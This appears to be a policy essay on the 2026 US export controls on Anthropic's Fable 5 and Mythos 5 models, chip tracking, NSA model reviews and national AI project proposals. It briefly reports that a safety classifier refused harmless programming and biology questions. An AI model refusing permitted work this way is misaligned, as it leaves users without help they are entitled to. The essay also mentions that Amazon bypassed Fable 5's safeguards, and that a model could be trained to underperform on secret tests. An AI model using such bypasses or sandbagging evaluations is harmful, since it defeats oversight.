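It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The company mentioned no request to fix it in either of its two statements. It did produce a fix during the talks, a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, which suggests that the order achieved something. But the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, and some users complained after Fable 5 returned that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

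The quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which gives Sacks's denial some support. But this was only a request, and OpenAI had not yet put the model on general sale.

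### Foreign researchers, allies and defenders

Anthropic's foreign researchers lost the right to work with the company's newest models. Rozenshtein warned that a restriction like this could exclude the people needed to repair the safeguards. If it became permanent, American AI companies would also struggle to recruit abroad. The exemption of 26 June restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks but did not mention Fable 5.

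Scientists elsewhere lost access to Fable 5, and academics from Johns Hopkins and other universities joined the public calls to restore it, according to Defense One (2026). The direct damage to research was probably small, because few projects can have depended on a model that had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

A longer ban could have been much worse for universities. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, a laboratory could have kept Fable 5 for its American members while excluding its foreign doctoral students. The exemption for fundamental research would probably not have helped, because it covers the results scientists publish, not the controlled tools they use. Anthropic took a step towards sorting users by changing its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer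 presumes this change was an attempt to comply with the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They argue that advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country relying on American models now knows Washington can withdraw them within days. They regard this mainly as a future danger, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. Still, the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the shutdown renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

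The order also affected American defenders, whom it was meant to protect. Companies had been using Mythos models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, complained of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

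The letter's arguments are in some tension. If other models are about as good at finding flaws, defenders lost little because they could have switched to one of them. But if Mythos 5 was much better, attackers would have gained a lot from it too. The signatories' case is strongest when the two models are considered separately. Amazon's bypass gave Fable 5 users abilities they could already get elsewhere, while the order denied the full strength of Mythos 5 to approved defenders, who were not the source of the problem.

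### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court, so the legal challenge came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its employees in Canada would have lost access to the models even if Anthropic had been able to keep them running for Americans.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion also said that each day without the model threatened its survival, TechSpot reported. That was a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for only three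 days. Legion's challenge to the department's authority did not depend on that claim. In that challenge, Legion raised the same doubts about remote access that export lawyers had raised within days of the order.

Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no judge ruled on the department's reading of the law, and the department could use the same reading against another company.

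### Unpublished reasons

Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited the legal powers and the risk of military intelligence use, but gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. The department did not publish the letter, and outsiders learned the legal grounds because reporters obtained copies.

Congress was not much better informed. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. Their understanding of it came from public accounts and conversations with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and whether officials had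 followed the public notice process in section 4817. Any of these answers might have shown that the order was justified.

The members offered to hold a classified meeting, so the department could have answered them without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Anthropic's post named the models it had compared and described in general terms what they could do, without printing the prompts that had got past the safeguards. The government could have safely published a similar comparison if it had one that supported the opposite conclusion.

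In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. An application to export one item may therefore receive more official scrutiny than an order that stops a product worldwide.

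The reasons for lifting the controls are only slightly clearer. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The withdrawal letter listed commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the detailed terms are undisclosed and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it had a stake in this criticism, but the absence of a hearing or appeal is a fact.

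### What the short duration shows

The order lasted less than three weeks, which counts in the government's favour. Public rule-making had taken months or years to settle some of the chip controls, and officials could not have waited that long to address a truly dangerous flaw in a public model. The letter allowed them to stop access the same day, examine the problem with the company and reverse the decision once they were satisfied. Fable 5 returned worldwide, and the government did not turn the temporary measure into a permanent licensing system for it, which is some evidence against the fear that security powers only ever grow.

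But the order applied "until further notice", and it ended because both sides wanted a deal. The administration had reason to worry that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable AI companies and could send senior staff to Washington almost every day, while a small developer might have waited much longer.

The speed also reduced accountability, because the controls ended before a court could rule on them and before Kessler testified. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Executive Order 14409 had described early government access to new models as voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

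## Does controlling computing power require surveillance?

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. Chip controls have a similar problem, because a ban on sending chips to China is hard to enforce unless someone knows where the chips are. Officials can find out by methods that range from checking ordinary sales records to inspecting the computation itself. The more intrusive methods would let a government or a company watch people who have nothing to do with China or smuggling.

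### Why chip rules create a demand for information

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. The paper notes that anyone can set up such a company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. It argues that American controls are so broad partly because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip after it leaves the country.

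Each further restriction requires officials to know more. To enforce an export ban, they need to know where a chip is. To enforce a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, they also need to know who is using it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips exempts recommendation systems, so officials may also need to know what the chip is being used for.

Licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China already require the licence holder to identify the buyer's own customers, disclose who might use the chips remotely and keep out unauthorised users, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Tang and Tran, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubt that American officials can check much of this once the chips are in China.

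### Shipment records and the Chip Security Act

Shipment records are the least intrusive form of monitoring. An exporter records which chips it sold, who bought them and where it sent them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can ask to see the records. The records cover only the sale, so they go out of date if the buyer moves or resells the chips.

The Chip Security Act would extend monitoring of chips beyond their sale. House members introduced it in May 2025, arguing that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses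 to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a detailed version for the defence bill in June, though the December text may differ. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a signed statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or an electronic location check. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

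The department could also record each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information for this from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The Congressional Budget Office, which assessed the March version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected companies to have this information readily available. It estimated that the department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

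Such a record would also show American officials how much computing power many foreign companies own, which is valuable commercial information. A rival government that stole the record could use it to choose data centres to sabotage. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify an AI treaty. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide chip registry as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs. A register set up to catch smugglers could therefore become a means of controlling AI development in general.

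### Checking location by signal delay

An electronic location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The greatest possible distance between the server and the chip is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed.

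Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer still, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious regulator would still use the 1,500 km limit, since a smuggler could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre.

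Whether this is useful depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or mainland China. Answering a server in Seoul within the same time would prove much less, because Beijing is only about 950 km away. The nearest part of China is about 350 km from Seoul, so only an answer within a little over two milliseconds would rule China out.

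A fast response is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that does not respond may be in China, broken or switched off. If someone copies the secret key out of the chip, another device near the server can respond in its place. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Even a perfect location check would not identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass while a Chinese company was renting it.

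The server's operator, which could be a chipmaker or a government agency, learns the chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from the server, but not what the chip is computing. With several servers, the operator can narrow the chip's location to the area that falls within all of the distance limits, so the owner's privacy depends partly on how many servers there are and where they are placed. Regular checks could also reveal when a company moves its equipment or shuts it down.

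Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks could place a chip only to within a few hundred miles, and that Nvidia has developed software that can identify the country where some chips are running. They see these checks mainly as a way for investigators to decide which chips to look into first. This use is realistic because a slow or missing response justifies an inquiry but does not prove smuggling.

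The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

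### Identity checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can identify customers who rent chips over the internet, which a location check cannot do. In a know-your-customer check, the company collects details such as the customer's name, address and source of payment. It already measures how much computing power each customer uses for billing, and it can cut a customer off at once. Rented chips are therefore easier to monitor than sold ones, though a customer can still hide behind an intermediary.

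The Remote Access Security Act, now before the Senate, would give the Commerce Department clear authority to apply export controls to foreign users of cloud services. It does not specify which customers would need a licence, but Tang and Tran expect it to lead to stricter identity checks. The defence bill released in December goes further. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would oblige the department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

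The department had already proposed a separate rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers were foreign, the companies would have to ask their American customers too.

Identity records stay mostly with the cloud company, but the government can demand them. They could help police investigate fraud and help an intelligence agency learn which foreign laboratories are starting large AI projects. Customers who dislike this can move to a provider outside American control, and the United States would then know less about them.

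### Reports of large training runs

A government can also require developers or cloud companies to report any training run above a certain size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

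Such a report tells officials who is training a large model and roughly how much computing power it needs. This reveals less than the training data or the model's weights would, but a competitor would still like to know it. Officials could also use the reports to decide which companies to subsidise or investigate. The number of operations does not show whether a model is dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it is an indirect measure, but prefer it because tests of a finished model may miss unknown dangers and come too late to stop its training.

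Developers can avoid a reporting rule by splitting a large job among several cloud accounts. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought the government might have to set the reporting threshold ten times lower if a developer could use about ten clusters. To spot related accounts, a cloud company might then have to compare when customers log in, how they pay and how they organise their work. A reporting rule for a few very large projects could therefore lead to detailed monitoring of many small ones. Others in the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would still cover few ordinary users, since typical research needs far less computing power than the largest models.

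### Inspecting the computation

The most intrusive method is to examine what the chip is computing. A monitoring component inside the chip could, for example, look for signs that someone was using a model to plan a cyberattack. The component might have access to the user's program, data and model, including trade secrets or medical records. Whoever controlled it could use that access for espionage or political surveillance.

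Ball (2025), an AI policy researcher, acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a component in the chip could detect misuse of open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor how people use them. He nevertheless thinks the drawbacks outweigh this advantage. In his view, the component would be at least a security weakness that the government had forced on all advanced AI hardware. At worst, it would be a backdoor, a hidden way into a device, through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. He also expects some users to move to an underground market.

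Ball cites a real example of the danger. Congress requires telephone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible for the police, and hackers linked to China used the wiretap systems to get into American telecommunications networks, which helped a foreign government spy.

CNAS replies that it depends on the hardware's design. It cites the Clipper chip as a bad example. The National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls, with a built-in way for officials to listen. CNAS's good example is Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the iPhone's processor that helps ensure the phone runs only legitimate system software. Both are hardware security features, but only Clipper gave the government access to private information.

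A protected component in an AI chip could count the chip's operations and sign the total with a secret key. An inspector could add up the totals from a group of chips and compare them with a legal limit without seeing the data or the model. Another design would limit how many chips could exchange data at high speed, making it difficult to combine them to train a large model, and would not need to report anything. In a third design, each chip would need a licence for a set number of operations and would slow down or stop when it had used them up. This would protect privacy, but it would also let the issuer disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

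These designs largely answer Ball's objection about surveillance when a rule concerns only location or scale, but they do not fully answer his objection about security. If an outside party can change a chip's limits, as CNAS suggests, an attacker may learn to change them too. The designs also cannot enforce a rule about purpose, because a count of operations cannot distinguish a recommendation system from a general-purpose model. A government that wants to exempt only recommendation systems must therefore trust the user or examine the computation more closely.

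Huizenga's proposal states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, meaning a way to disable chips remotely, or a feature that seriously weakens their cybersecurity, but it does not forbid the department to require either. It also lets the department add "enhanced" mechanisms later, after assessing their costs and the risk of new weaknesses.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

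The Chinese government has accused Nvidia of selling chips that already contain such features. In July 2025, soon after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued publicly that a kill switch would help hackers.

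China's regulator made the accusation without publishing technical evidence, and it had an obvious motive, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia had a commercial motive to deny it. A foreign customer cannot easily check whether the accusation is true, because the chip is very complex and its full design is secret.

A tracking law may therefore cost American companies sales even if their chips contain no backdoor. Tang and Tran warn that stricter monitoring gives other governments a counterintelligence reason to develop their own computing infrastructure. An open design that independent engineers could test would reduce suspicion of backdoors, though a government that wanted an excuse to favour its own chipmakers could still reject it.

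### Universities and foreign researchers

Huizenga's proposal would not require American universities to track the chips in their own buildings, but a university abroad that bought the same chips could face inspections or location checks. The option of a signed statement is mainly for companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company operating in Brazil could therefore use it more easily than a Brazilian university, which would first have to persuade the Commerce Department that it was reliable. The proposal does not require tracking for chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, so many of the graphics cards that small laboratories use should be exempt.

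Reporting rules could affect domestic universities if the threshold fell far enough. A government might start at 10^26 operations and lower the limit tenfold to catch projects split into smaller parts. If efficiency then rose sixfold in a year, the government would have to lower the limit again, to about 1.7 × 10^24. About 540 H200s could perform that many operations in 90 days, on the assumptions used earlier for chip thresholds. The University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 comparable chips in 2024. Most academic projects would still fall well below the limit, but a few large ones would not.

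Foreign researchers who rent computing power would notice identity checks sooner. Research groups often share one cloud account that a professor pays for, so the cloud company may know the professor's name but not the students'. If a licence depends on who has access, the university would have to find out each member's nationality and perhaps give some members separate accounts. Depending on how the Commerce Department defines remote access, a Chinese doctoral student in Boston could need permission for work that an American in the same group could do without it.

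Much of this burden is avoidable. If the department required checks only for very large rentals, most students could keep working without proving their nationality. A lower limit would catch more attempts to split a large project into smaller rentals, but it would require cloud companies to collect and keep personal information about many researchers whose work poses no threat. Tang and Tran suggest such monitoring may need clear rules on what companies collect, how long they keep it and who can use it for what purpose.

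## Who gains control when AI is treated as a security matter?

If a government wants to keep dangerous AI models from the wrong people, someone has to decide which models are dangerous and who may use them. In the United States, intelligence and White House officials have taken on much of this work since June 2026, through a programme they describe as voluntary. Some writers want the government to go further and lead a single national project to build the most advanced AI.

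### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which sets out four steps:

1. Officials use a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can attack computer systems.
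2. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes a threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials, and the government shares its assessment with developers "as appropriate".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

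In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model before everyone else does.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge an NSA decision.

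Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of the process is optional. A developer can decline to hand over its model, but the NSA can still designate the model using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). A designation has no legal consequences under the order itself, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help. But other officials could cite a designation to justify compulsory measures, such as export controls.

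The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation also found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on the functions an organisation performs.

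### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like this process, before officials had worked out the details. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it only to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

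OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI publicly objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The company went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

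The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

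Critics think the official's description is formally true but not true in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. The law firm HSF Kramer warned that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the programme. It also noted that Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model and worked with them before the controls came, so cooperation may offer little protection.

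OpenAI was legally free to refuse. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had, and that uncertainty gives officials much of their influence. A licensing law would give them more formal power, but it could also require them to state their criteria and hear appeals.

### A framework few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. Three days later they reviewed it in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish it.

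Some of the framework's contents leaked in August, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review the framework would limit employees' access to a model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are sensible because a government copy of a powerful model gives spies another copy to steal. If anyone independent could inspect them, the logs could also help expose officials who misused a model.

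Rocco reports in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* that a coalition of 28 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed basic unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

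The government's role may be larger than either the order or the GPT-5.6 episode suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" out of public view. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, compared this to a secret regulatory regime. Two days later the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it was responding to reports about a different matter, a request to pause cryptography research.

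VandeHei did not name the models or explain what "rejected" meant. The developers may have agreed that the models were too dangerous to release, or officials may have threatened to use export controls. If officials did reject models, the White House's account from July, in which companies alone decide whether to release a model, is no longer accurate.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

While the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at RUSI, predicted that treating access to AI as a security matter would lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Later events give each prediction some support.

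Hurel used the term "fragmentation" to mean that companies and governments would settle access case by case, without shared public criteria. This is largely what happened that summer. Anthropic received a compulsory order from the Commerce Department, while OpenAI received a request from the White House. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach".

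But security policy did not create this problem. Hurel traces it to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and companies had since set up their own access schemes for cybersecurity researchers. The new framework could even reduce fragmentation if officials apply it to every developer in the same way, though outsiders cannot check whether they do.

Hurel argues that exclusion falls mainly on other countries, which may respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, including Chinese models. Ordinary foreign users were excluded only briefly, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became widely available within weeks. Early access may be a more lasting problem, since in October Conner still could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that European governments had joined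 Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to advanced models.

It is harder to show that these restrictions are driving other countries away. Hurel mentions a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" model. Hurel also mentions the regional model Latam-GPT, but Chile's president announced it in February, before the American restrictions began.

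Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures do not show how much of the rise came after 12 June. Chinese models are also cheap, which matters a lot to developers who use the service to compare prices. A better test would be whether foreign customers left American models faster after that date than before.

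Hurel considered capture the more serious risk for AI companies. A government can more easily influence what companies sell if each has to negotiate alone. In a mild example, OpenAI accepted a customer list it did not want. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, but it offers no evidence that they have done so.

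Companies can also influence the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to the draft framework in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours large developers because they have seen rules that smaller competitors must guess. Stan cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. However, Forlini reported that several smaller companies attended the August meeting, as did Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models.

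The choice of trusted partners also gives some organizations an advantage over others. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank with early access can repair its systems before other banks learn what is wrong with theirs. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Without published criteria or a public list of partners, voters might never find out about such a decision.

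### The case for central control

Few organisations can judge how dangerous a model would be in a cyberattack. Testing requires skilled hackers, realistic copies of important systems and sometimes secret knowledge of how foreign agencies operate. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test leading models this way. The civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year. Still, the centre tested both GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Fable 5, so agencies other than the NSA can do useful work. Congress could also fund more civilian testers.

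There are good reasons to keep parts of the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them without removing its dangerous abilities. Publishing tests based on undisclosed software flaws would reveal those flaws to attackers, and a foreign spy agency could use published scores to decide which model was most worth stealing. Even knowing the exact threshold might help a developer stay just below it. But the criteria that qualify a hospital or a power company as a trusted partner seem much less useful to an attacker.

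The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Under the order, the agency can see such a model before the companies that need to repair their systems do. The order does create a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, and it provides for limits on how the government uses a developer's model. Those limits may be strict, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework.

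A central process could also be more predictable than the current one. War on the Rocks argues that sudden American pauses push users towards Chinese models, and calls for a formal review body of the kind the order was written to avoid.

### China's published rules

China already requires security reviews of some generative AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices.

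The main tests are public. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 types of risk and requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. A developer must test its model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

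China's regulator looks for different dangers from those that concern the NSA. Its list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy. A government can therefore use a security review to control political speech, even if it publishes the rules.

Published rules do not make every decision clear. The Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), quoted an employee of a Hangzhou company that had failed its first review without learning exactly why. The company passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months. But Chinese developers can read the standard before they apply, and the regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing, of which there were 346 by March 2025. The rules also exempt companies and research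 institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public.

### A single national AI project

Both countries' reviews leave companies to build the models, whereas a national project would give the government a central role in development too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a start-up cannot protect the weights of a superhuman AI system from Chinese spies, while a government could move the core researchers to a secure site and vet them. He also argued that a project with a safe lead could slow down to solve safety problems. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

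Neither proposal requires the government to own the AI companies. Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture or something like defence contracting, and the commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies.

Supporters also hope a single project would reduce racing. If three American companies are at similar stages of development, each may cut its safety tests short for fear that the others will release first. Merging them would remove that pressure within the United States. But it might increase pressure from abroad, because China could see a state project as an attempt to gain military dominance and speed up its own work in response.

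The research organisation Forethought weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It was unsure whether a single project would reduce racing overall, or whether it would be more secure, since a national project would have better protection but attract more determined spies. It was more confident that a single project would concentrate power. A president or chief executive who misused the project's models would no longer face rival companies with similar capabilities, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress, courts and journalists to watch the people in charge.

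In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superhuman AI is self-defeating. If the technology would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. Hendrycks and his co-authors think China would probably notice such a large project, making the project an obvious target for the sabotage they expect between great powers.

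Much of this disagreement depends on whether the government can protect model weights without taking over development. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. The researchers thought companies would need help from the national security community to reach that level. The government could give that help to several competing companies, and require them to accept it, without merging them. This would cost more than protecting one site, but it would keep the competition that Forethought considers an important check on power.

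Executive Order 14409 gives officials early access to models and a say in who uses them next, but it does not require companies to protect their weights better. It therefore centralises some power without providing the main security benefit that supporters of a national project want. But it also leaves several American companies with models of similar strength, so no official or executive controls the only model that strong.

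## When have governments asked researchers to withhold findings?

The NSA has tried to influence what researchers publish since the 1970s, decades before it took on its role in judging AI models in 2026. Its main concern has been cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The agency both breaks and protects codes, so a published discovery can make one job easier and the other harder.

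### The 1977 letter

Until the mid-1970s, intelligence agencies did almost all the advanced work on cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a related system that later protected much of the internet.

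In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that published much of the research on encryption. He warned that American arms-export rules covered technical information about encryption as well as equipment, so authors and publishers who shared such work with foreigners without a licence could face prosecution. Journalists discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own.

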